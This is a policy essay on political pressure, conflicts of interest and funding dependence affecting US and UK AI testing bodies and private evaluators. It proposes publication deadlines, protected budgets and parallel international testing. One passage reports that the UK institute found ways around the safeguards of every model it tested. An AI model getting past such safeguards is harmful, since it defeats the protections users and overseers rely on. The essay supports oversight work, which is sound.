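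The administration's wider policy in autumn 2026 left much of the oversight to the companies. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) quotes the president supporting "tremendous self-regulation". Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing. They can investigate after something has gone wrong, but neither does CAISI's job of finding out in advance what a model can do. The White House also hasn't said how it will check that companies keep the voluntary promises they made in September.

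Britain's institute has been through less upheaval. It began as a government task force in 2023, and its first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on after the change of government in 2024. In February 2025, ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said the institute wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its remit, and a future minister could narrow it again, but the institute has kept publishing results about dangerous capabilities.

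### Attacks on private evaluators

Private evaluators face political pressure too, although no minister can dismiss them. In September 2026, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for links to those companies and to effective altruism.

One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That addresses the concern about a formal tie during the investigation, but discussions about a board seat usually start before the appointment, so it would help to know when these began.

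Links to effective altruism are a weaker reason to exclude an evaluator than financial ties, family ties or a recent job. A belief that AI could be catastrophic may bias an evaluator towards alarming conclusions, but other people have beliefs about AI too, including officials who think the danger is exaggerated. If a government screened evaluators for their opinions, it could remove the ones most likely to criticise its policy and claim to be protecting independence. Rules about money, family and recent jobs leave officials less room to do this because they can apply to everyone.

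In a field this small, political attacks may also affect which evaluators get access. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the White House may prefer an evaluator that officials like. Accenture seems less exposed to such attacks than METR, for reasons mostly unrelated to which would do the better evaluation.

### Promoting the industry as well as testing it

The US government also once gave one agency both jobs. The Minerals Management Service leased offshore oil fields, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the government split up the agency, and a presidential commission found that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight.

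Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012.

CAISI has a similar conflict. When the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in 2025, it told the center to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If CAISI published serious evidence against an OpenAI model, European regulators could use it to justify the sort of rule CAISI is supposed to resist.

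The latest name puts "Advancing Innovation" before "Standards". It also includes a term for AI that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The name doesn't determine what testers find, but it suggests which findings their superiors would prefer.

The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment. On the day the government renamed the institute, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and five months later the government signed a similar agreement with OpenAI.

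A government can still publish bad news about its own country's industry. ABC News gives the example of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. Because the agency tests year after year by a set method, a poor result looks routine, and people would notice if a well-known car were missing from the results.

CAISI's known 2026 evaluations focus on Chinese models, which looks like favouritism, though it may also be because those models' weights are much easier to get. The UK institute has published unwelcome results about American models, and in 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But because that finding applied to every company, it didn't embarrass any one of them much. A much harder test of the institute's independence would be finding a serious flaw in a Google DeepMind model the week before launch,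 while ministers were asking Google to build a data centre in Britain.

### Terms, budgets and publication

A fixed term for the head of a testing body would help only if the law also limited the reasons for dismissal. McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law let the president end it early. American courts have also become more sceptical of limits on the president's power to remove officials. A legislature could at least require the government to send it written reasons for any dismissal within a few days. That wouldn't prevent the dismissal, but it would make it harder to hide that an unwelcome result was the reason.

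A public testing body's funding also needs protection. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support, according to ABC News. OpenAI may well want a competent tester, but a body that needs a developer's help to get its budget has a reason to keep that developer happy. Congress could reduce this dependence by setting CAISI's budget for five years at a time.

Compulsory fees are another option, but they can make a testing body financially dependent on the companies it oversees. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual supplied between 12% and 15% of its income. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history, and a congressional investigation blamed the collapse largely on supervisors' delays. If five AI developers paid equal fees, each would supply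 20%, though the risk is smaller if they can't switch to another regulator.

A duty to publish seems the most useful domestic safeguard, because general transparency laws have worked badly here. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the government's new process for advanced AI remained confidential. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for documents on the voluntary testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

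A better law would set a publication deadline in advance, so that a missing report would be obvious. For example, it could require CAISI to publish a summary within 30 days of a model's release, including what it couldn't test and how long it had to test the model. CAISI could leave out details that would help an attacker, but it would have to describe what it left out and give the full report to a congressional committee.

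Stein and colleagues also want developers to commit, before a test, to how they will respond to each level of result. The same idea could restrain governments. If the Commerce Department had published its threshold for restricting a model before June 2026, outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic's models crossed it.

### Checks from other countries

Foreign regulators helped after the second 737 MAX crash. China grounded the plane the next day and the EU the day after that, both before the FAA. European regulators then carried out their own review before letting it fly again. But most countries had originally accepted much of the FAA's certification, so the plane had gone through few independent checks even though many regulators had approved it.

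The bank study suggests that countries should test the same model at the same time rather than take turns. State and federal examiners had often overseen a bank together. After they began to alternate, banks got better ratings than a comparison group and reduced their capital slightly. Agarwal and colleagues warn that sharing oversight with a lenient regulator can dilute a strict one's control. If the UK institute accepted CAISI's results every other year to save money, it could have the same problem.

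Public testing bodies also need separate access to models if their tests are to be independent. Suppose Britain, the EU and the United States each test a model, and each has a 50% chance of withholding a damaging result. If they decide independently, all three will withhold it only 12.5% of the time. But suppose there is a 40% chance that American pressure silences all three, and otherwise each independently has a one-in-six chance of withholding the result. Each still withholds it half the time, but the chance that all three do rises to about 40%. Because Britain may need the US government's help to get American models, its institute may not yet be much of an independent check on that government.
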